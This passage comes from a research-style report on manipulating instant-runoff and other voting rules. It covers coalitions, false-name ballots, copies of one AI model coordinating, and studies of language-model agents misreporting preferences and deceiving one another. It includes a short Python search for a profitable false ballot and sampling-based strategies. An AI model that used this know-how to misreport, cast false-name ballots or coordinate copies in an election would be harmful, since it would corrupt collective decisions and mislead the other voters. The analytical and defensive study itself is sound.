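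Holliday and colleagues scored each ballot by how much it raised the voter's utility compared with honest voting, divided by the difference in utility between the voter's most and least preferred candidates. A negative score means the voter would have done better by voting honestly. For comparison, they computed the average score of an ideal manipulator who knows everyone else's ballot and always casts the one that gives the highest utility.

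The ideal manipulator did quite well against IRV, better than against some of the other rules, but the networks did not do well against it. First-choice totals, which an ordinary poll provides, helped somewhat with three candidates but weren't enough to make manipulating IRV profitable with six. The majority matrix was more useful. In two of the three models used to generate elections, large enough networks could profit from it under all eight rules, though the profit varied a great deal. Adding the size of each win made little difference except under Borda and Black.

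Networks that knew only the honest winner did surprisingly well against IRV, achieving 30% to 40% of the ideal manipulator's gain. Part of the reason is probably that knowing the winner helps a voter judge when a misreport is worth the risk. A misreport can't help a voter whose favourite is about to win, or hurt one whose last choice is about to win. That is true under any rule, yet the same information produced almost no gain, or a loss, against Minimax and Split Cycle. IRV may differ because it gives voters an obvious misreport to try, which is moving their second choice to the top as a compromise.

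Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable rules overall because there was less to gain from manipulating them, not because they were harder for the networks to learn. With head-to-head information, the networks came closer to the ideal gain under those two rules than under IRV. IRV's resistance to manipulation therefore depends more on the manipulator knowing little about the other ballots, and it would weaken as the manipulator learned more.

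An ideal manipulator gained more as the number of candidates rose from three to six, but the networks captured a shrinking share of that gain. The results for IRV also depend on the tie-breaking rule, since one voter can change the result only when the count is very close. When candidates tied for last place, the study followed every possible elimination and then drew lots among the resulting winners. Other tie-breaking rules gave noticeably different results with three candidates and an even number of voters.

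### Why the networks are not a ceiling

The researchers trained each of these small networks for a single task. An average training run used about 600 batches of 512 elections, or roughly 300,000 elections. Holliday and colleagues chose a plain design so that no type of information would have an advantage. They say the method is infeasible beyond six candidates because the network needs a separate output for every ranking. The networks also had to learn the effects of IRV's eliminations from examples, whereas an AI agent can run the count.

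That may be a large advantage, judging by later work with a stronger kind of network. In *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, Li, Shah and Giusti (2026) trained graph neural networks, which represent voters and candidates as linked points, to imitate standard voting rules. Given all the ballots in elections with 100 voters and 20 candidates, the networks identified the Borda winner every time but the IRV winner only 49% of the time, although a short program gets both right every time.

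Li and colleagues also trained networks to vote strategically, with about a fifth of the voters misreporting. These networks gained an advantage even when they were given only their own preferences. The researchers then trained the voting rule against them, and in many tests newly trained strategic networks could no longer gain an advantage. The defence was less reliable when the networks were told who would win an honest vote, the same information that was so useful against IRV. But the voting rules were themselves neural networks, so these experiments did not test IRV. Experiments that put every other ballot in a language model's prompt, like those in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), also can't show how well IRV resists manipulators with limited information.

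### How often misreporting pays, and how much

In a large electorate, one ballot almost never changes the result, so researchers measure the incentive to misreport preferences in other ways. These measures can produce different rankings of the same voting rules.

Eggers and Nowacki measure a voter's expected gain, which weights each possible benefit by its probability given the voter's beliefs about the likely result. The fivefold gap they found between plurality and IRV widens as those beliefs become vaguer and as more voters vote strategically.

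When voters have precise beliefs about the other ballots and everyone else votes honestly, more voters could gain by voting strategically under IRV than under plurality, but each gains less. A person filling in one ballot may not bother for a tiny expected gain. An agent that votes thousands of times, with almost no effort per calculation, could collect many such gains if its beliefs were precise enough and the other voters stayed honest.

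Green-Armytage instead measured how often some group of voters could all benefit by misreporting their preferences, assuming that they know the other ballots and can coordinate. He simulated elections from random preferences, from positions in a space of political issues, and from 21,474 responses to American surveys in which people rated politicians from 0 to 100. Overall, IRV was the least vulnerable of eight rules. Borda, approval voting, range voting (in which voters score the candidates) and Coombs (which eliminates the candidate with the most last places) were the most vulnerable.

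Evidence from real ballots supports the same conclusion. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* uses two datasets, one from Netflix users' film ratings and one from 162 American elections. A much smaller proportion of elections were manipulable in the political data, but the voting rules had almost the same order of resilience in both datasets.

*Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* attributes IRV's resistance to manipulation to what it calls a Super Condorcet Winner, a candidate with an above-average share of first choices in every possible set of remaining candidates. Such a candidate has over half against any single rival and over a third in any group of three. Suppose C is a Super Condorcet Winner and a group of voters wants D to win instead. They would need C to be eliminated while D was still in. But everyone whose honest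 ballot counts for C in that round prefers C to D, so none of them belongs to the group, and the group can't take any votes away from C. C therefore keeps an above-average share and can't finish last.

Melgar fell just short of this standard in District 7. She beat both rivals head to head, but when three candidates remained she had 31.8% of the ballots, less than a third. This made possible the schemes that would have elected Engardio.

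How common Super Condorcet Winners are depends on how much voters agree. If every ranking is equally likely and the electorate is very large, *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* puts the chance that some group can manipulate IRV at 17% with three candidates, 50% with five, 88% with ten and 96% with fourteen. But if a fixed proportion of voters share one ranking and the rest vote at random, the chance of manipulation under IRV approaches zero as the electorate grows, however small that proportion is. The same holds under Minimax only if the proportion exceeds one in seven, and under plurality with five candidates only if it exceeds 23%.

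So Minimax and Split Cycle do worse than IRV against groups, although they did better against a single voter on a committee. These findings are compatible because the single voter can change only one ballot and usually has poor information, while the group can be any size and has full information. Someone choosing a rule has to decide which threat matters more.

The group measure is also a weak predictor of what people will do. De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau suggest reading it as a measure of regret, meaning how often a group would discover, once the ballots were public, that it could have done better by voting differently. To do so, the group would have needed to know the other ballots before the vote and have a way to coordinate.

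### Adding ballots on the strength of a poll

Campaigns that add ballots have the same problem with information. Deshpande and colleagues tested this by treating their 2023 Republican poll as uncertain. They resampled the 801 responses many times and applied each candidate's cheapest plan for reaching the top two. On the original poll, every plan works. The table shows how often each candidate took the place beside Donald Trump in the resampled polls:

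| Added ballots | Haley | Ramaswamy | DeSantis | Christie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 24.4% | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| Ramaswamy's plan: 1.25% for Christie | 46.7% | 38.6% | 9.7% | 5.0% |
| DeSantis's plan: 2% for Christie, 0.87% for DeSantis | 33.1% | 38.1% | 19.7% | 9.1% |
| Christie's plan: 3.75% for Christie, 0.87% for DeSantis | 11.5% | 37.9% | 23.8% | 26.8% |

Each plan improved the chances of the candidate it was meant to help, but succeeded less than 40% of the time. DeSantis's plan put Ramaswamy in second place almost twice as often as it put DeSantis there.

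With up to 5% added ballots, chosen to suit each resampled poll, DeSantis could have reached the top two in about 74% of the polls, compared with 20% under the fixed plan. The difference is only a rough measure of what he would lose by not knowing which version of the electorate was real, because the 5% limit sometimes allowed him more ballots than the fixed plan used.

Resampling probably understates the problem, because it accounts for chance in who answers a poll but not for a biased sample or voters who change their minds late. Deshpande and colleagues cite research on ordinary polls which found that the real error is often about twice the stated margin.

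They also prove that the only ballots a campaign can safely add, whatever the other ballots turn out to be, are those that rank its own candidate first. Adding ballots for a rival can hurt the campaign's candidate, for example if the rival then outlasts that candidate.

The guarantee applies to the candidate but not to voters, as the no-show paradox in Alaska showed. A voter deciding how to rank the candidates therefore has no equally safe option.

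Uncertainty can also make cooperation worthwhile. If a group of candidates know all the ballots, they can't all benefit from asking their supporters to rank the others in the group next, because the first of them to be eliminated gets nothing in return. Deshpande and colleagues show that the arrangement can improve every member's chances if nobody knows who will be eliminated first.

### Sampling elections instead of knowing them

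An agent that doesn't know the other ballots can replace them with many guesses. It starts from whatever evidence it has, such as polls, earlier votes or logs that it shares with other agents, and generates a large number of complete elections consistent with that evidence. It then adds each ballot it is considering to every simulated election, runs the counts, and submits the ballot with the highest average utility. With K simulated elections P₁ to P_K, it chooses the ballot b that maximises

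(1/K) × [u(b, P₁) + u(b, P₂) + … + u(b, P_K)],

where u(b, P) is the agent's utility for the candidate who wins when b joins the ballots in P.

Suppose an agent values A at 1, B at 0.6 and C at 0, and considers putting B first instead of A. In 1,000 simulated elections, the switch changes nothing in 980, elects B instead of C in 15, and elects B instead of A in five. The agent gains 15 × 0.6 = 9 and loses 5 × 0.4 = 2, for an average gain of 0.007 per election. It should therefore put B first, although the switch will almost certainly make no difference and might make things worse.

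The computation is manageable. Six candidates allow 720 complete rankings, so testing all of them on 10,000 simulated elections takes 7.2 million counts, or about seven seconds at a million counts a second. With twenty candidates, there are too many rankings to test. The agent could instead run the one-voter search on each of the 10,000 simulated elections, which would take less than five minutes in total. It could then compare how the ballots it found perform across all the elections. This could miss the ballot with the best average result, but it would find good ones if they were at all common.

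Generating elections that fit the evidence can be harder. Holliday and colleagues note that an agent who knows only the plurality ranking can simulate elections at random and discard those that don't match, because there are few possible rankings. With six candidates there are at most 4,683, counting ties. More detailed evidence makes the agent's answer more valuable, but it also makes this method slower. For example, a margin matrix for six candidates covers 15 pairs, and with ten voters each margin can take 11 values, which allows up to about 4 quadrillion combinations. Exact matches would be extremely rare, so the agent would have to accept near matches or use a more efficient sampling method.

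Two kinds of error remain. One comes from running too few simulations, and more computing power can fix it. If a ballot matters in one election out of 10,000, an agent needs about a million simulations to estimate that chance to within roughly 10%. The other comes from wrong or too limited evidence about the other ballots. More simulations don't fix that error, because they all rely on the same evidence.

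In District 7, a manipulator would have needed a nearly exact count of the other ballots. Engardio could have won if between 798 and 802 of his supporters had switched to Nguyen. A perfectly random poll of 1,000 voters, taken when three candidates remained, would have estimated the gap between Melgar and Nguyen with a standard error of about 900 votes, while the range that worked was only five votes wide. In roughly half the elections consistent with such a poll, no number of switchers would have elected Engardio. Even an agent that had seen all but 40 of the ballots would have been unsure of the gap by about five votes.

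An agent maximising expected gain for the Engardio supporters who ranked Nguyen second would aim instead for the much wider range, from 798 to 2,466 switchers, that defeats Melgar. It would choose a number near the middle, about 1,630, to leave room for an error of about 830 votes in either direction. That margin is still slightly less than one standard error of the poll, so the plan could easily fail, but it has a far better chance than an attempt to elect Engardio.

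A campaign that adds ballots for its own candidate can make its plan safer by adding more of them. Engardio needed 2,192. With the same poll, the standard error of his last-round deficit would have been about 1,130 votes, so adding 4,450 ballots would have covered an error of twice that size. Adding ballots for Nguyen would have taken fewer, but the number had to be between 798 and 1,605. The safest choice, about 1,200, would have left room for an error of only 400 votes, and adding more than that would have increased the risk.

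## Coalitions, copies and false identities

A single ballot changes the winner only when the other voters are almost exactly split, and such splits become rarer as the electorate grows. Suppose two candidates remain and each voter chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The candidates tie about 8% of the time with 100 other voters and about 0.8% of the time with 10,000. The typical gap between them grows with the square root of the number of voters, from about 10 votes among 100 voters to about 100 among 10,000.

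A coalition that keeps the same share of the electorate therefore gains power as the electorate grows. Among 100 voters, a 5% bloc has five members and the typical gap is 10 votes. Among 10,000 voters, it has 500 members and the typical gap is 100 votes. If everyone outside the bloc votes by coin toss, the five can choose the winner in about 32% of elections, while the 500 can do so in all but about one in three million.

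### The square-root threshold

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, proved a general result for scoring rules, such as plurality and Borda, with a fixed number of candidates and independent votes. In large electorates, a coalition much smaller than the square root of the number of voters can almost never change the result. A coalition much larger than the square root, but still a tiny share of all voters, can almost always choose the winner from among the candidates if two or more tie for the highest expected score from the other votes. If one candidate is expected to lead, the coalition can almost never stop that candidate from winning.

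Xia and Conitzer (2008), in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, extended the threshold to a much broader class of rules that includes STV. Under these rules, each ballot adds to a list of running totals, and the winner depends only on the order of the totals. For IRV, the totals record how many ballots each remaining candidate would have after every possible set of eliminations. There are 12 totals for three candidates and 80 for five. They also showed that if the coalition grows like *n* to the power *p*, with *p* below ½, its chance of having any power shrinks at least as fast as *n* to the power *p* − ½.

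*A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, by Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, states the assumptions explicitly. The number of candidates is fixed, the rule treats all voters alike, and votes are drawn independently from one distribution that gives every ranking some chance of appearing. Each candidate's chance of winning also stays above some fixed positive level, however large the electorate. Under these assumptions, in an electorate of *n* voters, a coalition of *c*√*n* can elect any candidate with a probability that approaches 1 as *c* grows. Under IRV, the probability that the coalition can change the result approaches 0 as *c* shrinks to 0.

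The assumption about every candidate's chances in effect requires the candidates to be tied in expected votes, because when people vote independently, a candidate with even a slight expected lead wins almost every large election. Suppose 9,500 people vote independently and a bloc of 500 others votes against A. If each independent voter has a 52% chance of backing A, A's expected lead among them is 380 votes, and the bloc overturns it about 89% of the time. At 55%, the expected lead is 950 votes and the bloc almost never succeeds.

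Real votes also split less evenly than coin tosses. The last round of New York's 2021 mayoral primary had 801,829 ballots. Coin tosses would typically have produced a gap of about 900 votes, but Adams led Garcia by 7,197. A bloc of 3,000, large enough to decide nearly every coin-toss election of that size, could not have reversed this result.

The theorem's numbers are too cautious to apply directly. For three equally popular candidates and a 90% chance of success, Mossel and colleagues' formula requires a coalition of about 386√*n* members. A 5% bloc is that large only when the electorate reaches about 60 million. The comparison of 500 with 100 is therefore a guide to how power grows, but it doesn't guarantee the outcome of a particular election.

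Power here means the ability to elect a candidate, whether or not the coalition's members want that candidate. A coalition whose members all want the same candidate seldom needs to misreport its preferences. If the other voters are evenly split and the coalition is much larger than the typical gap between candidates, ranking its favourite first puts that candidate ahead in every round.

These results also weaken the case for computational hardness as a protection. Procaccia and Rosenschein point out that under scoring rules, a manipulator can usually use a coalition's size and the expected scores to tell whether it has any power, without searching through ballots. This works even when coalition members' votes have different weights, because only their total weight matters, although solving the manipulation problem exactly can be NP-hard in that case.

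The same pattern holds when a manipulator adds ballots. Xia (2012), in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?*, proved that in large elections with independent votes, the minimum number needed is almost always zero, of order √*n*, of order *n*, or infinite because no number would work. The infinite case cannot arise under IRV if the manipulator can choose the rankings on the added ballots, since enough first-choice votes will elect any candidate. Xia notes that the theorem doesn't show which case is most common or how large an electorate must be for the pattern to appear.

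### Copies of one model

People who would gain by misreporting their preferences together first have to find one another. They then have to agree on a plan and decide who casts which ballot, preferably without alerting the other side. Each has to trust the others to vote against their own stated views, and no one can check this if the ballot is secret.

Copies of one AI model avoid several of these difficulties. If they have the same information and goal, they may well choose the same ballot without communicating. A principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for) can also instruct a thousand copies without having to persuade them. However, the copies still need to know how everyone else is voting, and copies that serve different principals may have different goals.

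Arriving at the same ballot is not always useful. Suppose copies of one model had filled in the ballots of the 3,316 Engardio supporters in District 7 who ranked Nguyen second, and had known every other ballot. Electing Engardio still requires between 798 and 802 of them to switch to Nguyen:

| How the copies choose | Number who switch | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| All cast the same false ballot | 3,316 | Melgar |
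| Each switches with a probability of 24.1% | 800, give or take 25 | Engardio about 8% of the time |
| Each tosses a fair coin | 1,658, give or take 29 | Nguyen |
| Copies numbered 1 to 800 switch | 800 | Engardio |

If all the copies cast the same false ballot, they overshoot and get the same result as honest voting. If each copy tosses a coin to choose its ballot, that is enough to elect Nguyen, their second choice. To elect Engardio reliably, the copies must divide the roles more exactly, which a principal can arrange by numbering them. Human supporters could follow a numbered list too, but someone would have to recruit them, and some might refuse or misunderstand.

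Language models often make the same choices without communicating. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told simply to pick an answer, the models in the main comparison agreed with each other more often than people did. Their advantage narrowed under instructions to guess a partner's answer or to coordinate, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. Agreement was substantially higher among models from the same family.

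More reasoning did not help the models coordinate. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often produced an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. Election organisers could disrupt agreement based on list position by showing each agent the candidates in a different order. That would do little against copies that had calculated the same best ballot or were following instructions.

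*LLM Voting* (2024) compared people's votes in a participatory budgeting experiment with those of GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, which are now old models. The agents voted more uniformly than people, even when the researchers gave them varied personas. Raising the randomness of the agents' output brought the diversity of their votes up to the human range but made the votes less accurate. None of these experiments put copies of one model in an IRV election where they could gain by misreporting, so they show that agents' choices are correlated but not how well a coalition of copies would perform.

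Correlation can also hurt a coalition. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions, although some answers may have leaked into the models' training data. The errors of copies of a single model would probably be even more strongly correlated. If one copy misjudges how other people will vote, the rest are likely to make the same mistake, so adding more copies won't average it out.

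### One actor with many ballots

A thousand copies of an AI agent can cast a thousand ballots only if each copy has the right to vote. If nobody checks identities, though, one actor can cast several ballots by posing as several voters, which researchers call false-name voting. This adds ballots to the election, so the evidence on added ballots applies directly.

A voting rule is false-name-proof if no voter can benefit from casting extra ballots, whether or not the extra ballots match the first. IRV is not false-name-proof even with two candidates, when it is the same as majority rule. If A leads B by two votes to one, B's supporter can cast two more ballots for B, and B wins by three to two.

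Conitzer (2007) showed in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* that false-name-proof rules can do little. The result covers rules that may use chance, treat all candidates alike, and never reward a voter for abstaining. With some fixed probability, every such rule elects a candidate at random. The rest of the time, it draws two candidates at random and elects the one every voter prefers, or tosses a coin between them if the voters disagree.

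Suppose all voters rank A first among ten candidates. Even if the fixed probability is zero, A wins only a fifth of the time, when the two candidates drawn include A. If instead one of 10,000 voters prefers B to A and the rule draws those two, A's chance of winning falls from 100% to 50%.

*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) shows that a weaker requirement is almost as restrictive. This requirement rules out only gains from repeating one's own ballot, so a second, identical ballot can't give the voter a better result. The result can't be worse either, because the second ballot could have come from a real person with the same preferences, and the rule must also ensure that no one gains by abstaining. With strict preferences, the result therefore has to stay the same.

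A rule that meets both conditions must ignore how many people submit each ranking. If it doesn't use chance, it can't treat the candidates alike. For example, when one voter prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, the rule has to favour one candidate by name.

Repeating an honest ballot is also a selfish strategy. *Simpler Than You Think* found that selfish strategies needed the fewest ballots whenever a losing candidate could win with up to 20% more ballots. Where false identities are easy to create, a voter using them therefore doesn't need to search for a strategy. The voter can keep adding ballots for a favourite until there are enough or, if nobody publishes a running count, add many more than should be needed.

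Search can still reduce the number of false names needed in exceptional cases. In District 7, it would have cut the number needed to elect Engardio from 2,192 to 798. That saves about $14 at one cent per name and $139,400 at $100 per name, so computational hardness matters to a false-name voter only when names are already expensive.

False identities can also influence agents before they vote. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent answer questions after reading the opinions of five other agents, some of them instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two misleading opinions, but their accuracy fell sharply when three of the five were misleading. In several tasks, an agent built on a Qwen model was swayed more by another Qwen model than by GPT-4o. These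 questions had correct answers and the models were modest by current standards, but an actor with many names could try the same approach on agents that discuss their options before voting. Checking identities only when agents submit their ballots would not prevent this.

### Limiting identities

The most direct safeguard is to give each verified principal one ballot, so that a company running a thousand copies of an agent has the same vote as a person running one. This doesn't prevent misreported preferences, and agents that share a model could still coordinate the ballots of a thousand different people. Organisers also have to decide who counts as a principal. An actor can get more ballots by registering more companies if companies qualify, or by paying people for the use of their names if only people do.

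Many online votes have no register of eligible people. Organisers could instead ask each voter for a personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real person, designed not to reveal which person. This limits each person to one ballot only if the issuer gives out one credential per person and the organisers can detect a second use. People could still sell or lend their credentials, and anyone with credentials from two issuers might vote twice. The credential also doesn't prove that the person chose the ranking their agent submitted.

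Organisers could instead make extra ballots expensive. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, analyse votes between two options in which the first ballot is free and each further one costs *c*, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. When both options have support, the most responsive rule that never makes extra ballots worthwhile elects the leader with probability

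½ + *c* × (the leader's votes − the other option's votes),

up to a maximum of 1. With *c* at 0.1, a lead of five votes guarantees victory, so a large electorate almost always gets the majority's choice. For this rule to match ordinary majority voting exactly, each extra ballot has to cost at least half of what winning is worth.

The protection is much weaker if supporters can share the cost. Ten people who split the cost of an extra ballot each bear a tenth of it, so a rule that resists groups has to respond less to every vote. With *c* at 0.1 and a lead of 6,000 votes to 4,000, the best such rule elects the leader only about 54% of the time. Wagman and Conitzer show that no level of cost makes majority rule safe against coalitions of every size. Their example of a cost is solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out, but this is unlikely to deter today's AI agents.

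Another approach is to group agents that share a model, either by giving each model one vote or by reducing the weight of each additional copy. This would limit a principal who runs many copies, but honest principals may choose the same model. If 600 people use one model and 100 use another, one vote per model gives the 100 as much influence as the 600. The 600 also lose their separate votes, even if they gave their agents different instructions. Merging only identical ballots would preserve those differences, but a ranking with 600 sincere supporters would then count no more than a ranking with one.

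Model names are also a poor guide to which agents will give similar answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company were somewhat more alike, but more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Grouping by name would treat those two as independent. A principal could also spread its agents across several models to avoid grouping.

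When a question has a correct answer, organisers can compare the agents' reasons as well as count their votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that merges matching steps in the agents' reasoning and has another model judge the points where they diverge. In tests with small models, it was on average about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. Such a system can discount an error that many copies repeat. A vote about preferences has no such error to find, and 600 matching ballots may come from 600 people who want the same thing.

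## How language-model agents report preferences

An AI agent can manipulate a vote only if it can find a false ranking that gets a better outcome than a truthful one, and is willing to submit it. Its principal benefits only if the agent is pursuing the principal's goals. An agent can have the ability, the willingness or the loyalty without the other two, and researchers have mostly studied them separately, often in auctions and matching markets instead of votes.

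### Finding a profitable misreport

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* tests ability in voting itself, using a benchmark of 600 small elections. Each election has three to five candidates and five voters, one of them a language model. The voting rules are plurality, Borda, approval voting, IRV and Copeland, which scores candidates by their head-to-head wins. The prompt gives the model its true ranking, the other four ballots, the rule and the order for breaking ties, so it has full information, unlike the small neural networks that Holliday and colleagues trained.

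A program called an oracle finds the right answer to each election by brute force. It counts the votes with the model's honest ballot, then with every other ballot the model could submit, and records which ballots produce a winner the model truly prefers to the one its honest ballot produces. Five candidates can be ranked in 120 ways, but three can be ranked in only six, few enough to show in full. Suppose the model's true ranking is A, B, C. Two of the other voters rank C, B, A, one ranks B, C, A, and one ranks A, B, C.

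| Model's ballot | First choices for A, B and C | What happens | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (honest) | 2, 1, 2 | B drops out, C beats A 3–2 | C |
| A, C, B | 2, 1, 2 | B drops out, C beats A 3–2 | C |
| B, A, C | 1, 2, 2 | A drops out, B beats C 3–2 | B |
| B, C, A | 1, 2, 2 | A drops out, B beats C 3–2 | B |
| C, A, B | 1, 1, 3 | C has a majority | C |
| C, B, A | 1, 1, 3 | C has a majority | C |

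If the model votes honestly, its last choice wins. Two of the six ballots elect its second choice instead, and none elects its favourite, so the oracle marks those two as optimal.

Only half of the 600 elections contain a profitable misreport, so the benchmark can also detect a model that misreports when it has nothing to gain. The scoring distinguishes three kinds of misreport: those that produce a gain, those that miss an available gain, and those made when no gain was possible.

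The paper describes a plan to test four language models with four prompts, for 9,600 responses in all, but publishes no results from them. Its authors found no peer-reviewed study that had already measured how often such models succeed at manipulation. As a baseline, the paper reports that a randomly chosen ballot succeeds in 29.9% of the manipulable IRV elections, compared with 12.8% under Borda and 26.9% under plurality. A model that succeeded 30% of the time under IRV would therefore be doing no better than chance. The other half of the elections can't be manipulated, and there the random voter submits a false ballot about 93% of the time for no benefit, which makes it easy to tell from a skilled voter.

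The planned tests limit each answer to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, and the prompts ask for nothing but a ballot. That is far too little room to write out 120 recounts, so the benchmark measures how well a model reasons unaided. An agent that can run code needs only ten lines of Python:

```python
from itertools import permutations
def winner(ballots, order):
    left = list(order)
    while len(left) > 1:
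        tops = [next(c for c in b if c in left) for b in ballots]
        left.remove(min(reversed(left), key=tops.count))
    return left[0]
def best_ballot(truth, others, order):
    return min(permutations(truth),
               key=lambda b: truth.index(winner(others + [b], order)))
```

The first function counts an IRV election and breaks ties using `order`. The second tries every ranking and keeps the one whose winner is highest in the true ranking. It tries the honest ballot first, so it returns a false one only if that produces a better winner. In the example above, it returns B, A, C.

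The paper prints the oracle's procedure in full, so an agent could largely copy it. AI agents now routinely write and run much longer programs than this one. An agent with a code tool and the other ballots could find a misreport in an election of this size without serious difficulty, and with twenty candidates it could replace the loop with the one-voter search of Conitzer and colleagues. A low score on the benchmark would show that a model reasons poorly without a computer, but a capable manipulator would use one.

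### Misreporting without being told to

The benchmark's prompts are less suited to measuring willingness to vote strategically. One tells the model to vote according to its true preferences. Two tell it to get the best possible winner, and one of these also tells it to act as an expert in voting theory. The fourth reminds it that honest voting matters for collective decisions and then asks for a ballot. None of the prompts just gives the model its preferences and asks it to vote, so even a full set of results would not show how an agent votes by default.

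Better evidence comes from matching markets, in which a central procedure assigns people to jobs or schools using the rankings they submit. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had agents built on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash compete for five places on behalf of five job seekers, students or parents. Every agent knew everyone's preferences and how each company or school ranked its applicants. The prompts explained the procedure without naming it or mentioning whether honesty was the best strategy. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of market, procedure, model and set of preferences.

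| Procedure | Is honesty always best? | Honest agents | Honest people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance: places hold their best applicant so far and can still switch | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance: reruns the procedure without applications that only blocked others | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship: applicants pick in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
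| Top trading cycles: applicants trade their priorities | Yes | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 56–96% |
| Boston: every acceptance is final at once | No | Much lower than the rest | Many misreport |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison between agents and people, because Hoshino and colleagues reused the instructions and preferences from an experiment with people. The agents were more honest than the people under both procedures. The agents were also more honest under deferred acceptance, where lying never helps, than under the adjusted version, where it sometimes does. People had been more honest under the adjusted version.

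Under the Boston procedure, an applicant who is rejected by their first choice can lose a lower choice as well. In one of the study's sets of preferences, three job seekers want the same company most. If everyone reports honestly, one of the three is rejected there, finds their second and third choices already full, loses their fourth choice to someone with higher priority, and ends up with their last. If that job seeker had listed their second choice first, they would have got it, because they outrank the only other person who listed it first. Moving a second choice to the top in this way is the same idea as compromising under IRV.

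The agents often made misreports of this kind, and those who did mostly got a place they liked better or the same one. This slightly overstates their skill, because Hoshino and colleagues compared each result with the outcome if all five agents had been honest. When several agents lie at once, some may benefit from another's lie. Under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, misreports often backfired, even when the preferences offered a real opportunity to gain.

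The 95% honesty rate under deferred acceptance gives little reason to expect honest voting under IRV. Honesty is always an applicant's best strategy there, whereas the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules this out for IRV. The Boston results are a closer parallel, and they suggest that agents will misreport without being told to when they can see that it benefits them. They may do so less reliably under IRV if the opportunity is a push-over vote, which is harder to spot than a compromise. The agents in this study had no code tool, and the researchers ran GPT-5.2 with its extra reasoning switched off, so its mistakes are weak evidence of how a better-equipped agent would behave.

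Voters also have less reason to manipulate IRV in a large electorate, where one ballot almost never changes the result and voters know far less about each other than these agents did. The experiment more closely resembles a committee of agents that share their preferences before voting than a public election.

GPT-5.2 agents were less honest in markets for jobs than in markets for schools or nurseries, even though the procedures and preferences were the same. An agent's honesty in one kind of vote may therefore not predict its honesty in another.

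Language models also mislead each other in open conversation without being told to. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation where they gathered resources and could send each other messages, with prompts that never mentioned deception or strategy. When the agents' goals were fully aligned, 28.65% of messages were deceptive, compared with 21.65% when the agents were competing. Since deception was more common among agents with less reason to deceive, it can't all have been a calculated attempt to win. Because the study measured deception in messages rather than ballots, the rates are little evidence of how often an agent would misrank candidates.

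### How explanations change rankings

Some false rankings are plain mistakes. Under deferred acceptance a misreport never helps, so any misreport by an agent whose goal is the best result is an error. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, used this fact to test how prompt wording affects an agent's choices. They gave four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the role of students ranking four schools. They picked models that still made enough mistakes to study.

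On average, the models put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Three changes to the prompt had very different effects:

| Addition to the prompt | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| A description of what follows each acceptance or rejection | 1.7% |
| A statement that rejection only sends the application to the next choice | 0.2% |
| Requests to plan ahead or think about other students' beliefs | Worse overall |

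Briefly telling the models why honesty is safe worked better than asking them to reason harder. An organiser can't truthfully tell agents that an honest ranking will never hurt them under IRV. An agent that ran the ten-line program on the five-voter election would find a counterexample.

Zhu and colleagues also compared what the models wrote with what they did in auctions where bidding one's true value is always best. Telling the models that a bid determines whether they win, but not what they pay, reduced their average error from $3.20 to $1.95. Yet none of the 600 plans they wrote before bidding repeated the point. Asking them to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that did so from 2% to 43% but hardly changed the bids. An agent's explanation is therefore weak evidence of whether it voted honestly.

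Results can also differ sharply between models. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes an experiment in which two small models from Meta took part in an auction designed to make honest bids optimal. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one. An earlier run had understated Scout's honesty because the program that read its replies took the first number in each as the bid instead of the last. Researchers measuring how agents vote could make the same kind of error when extracting a ranking from a longer answer.

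### Telling the truth to one's own agent

When an agent votes on a principal's behalf, the principal can give the agent a false ranking, or the agent can submit a false ranking in the election. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) worked out when a principal has a reason to misreport to the agent.

An agent turns instructions into an action, such as a ballot. By changing the instructions, the principal can get any ballot that some set of instructions would produce, and no others. The most a principal can gain by misreporting to the agent is therefore

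value of the best ballot that any instructions would produce − value of the ballot that honest instructions produce,

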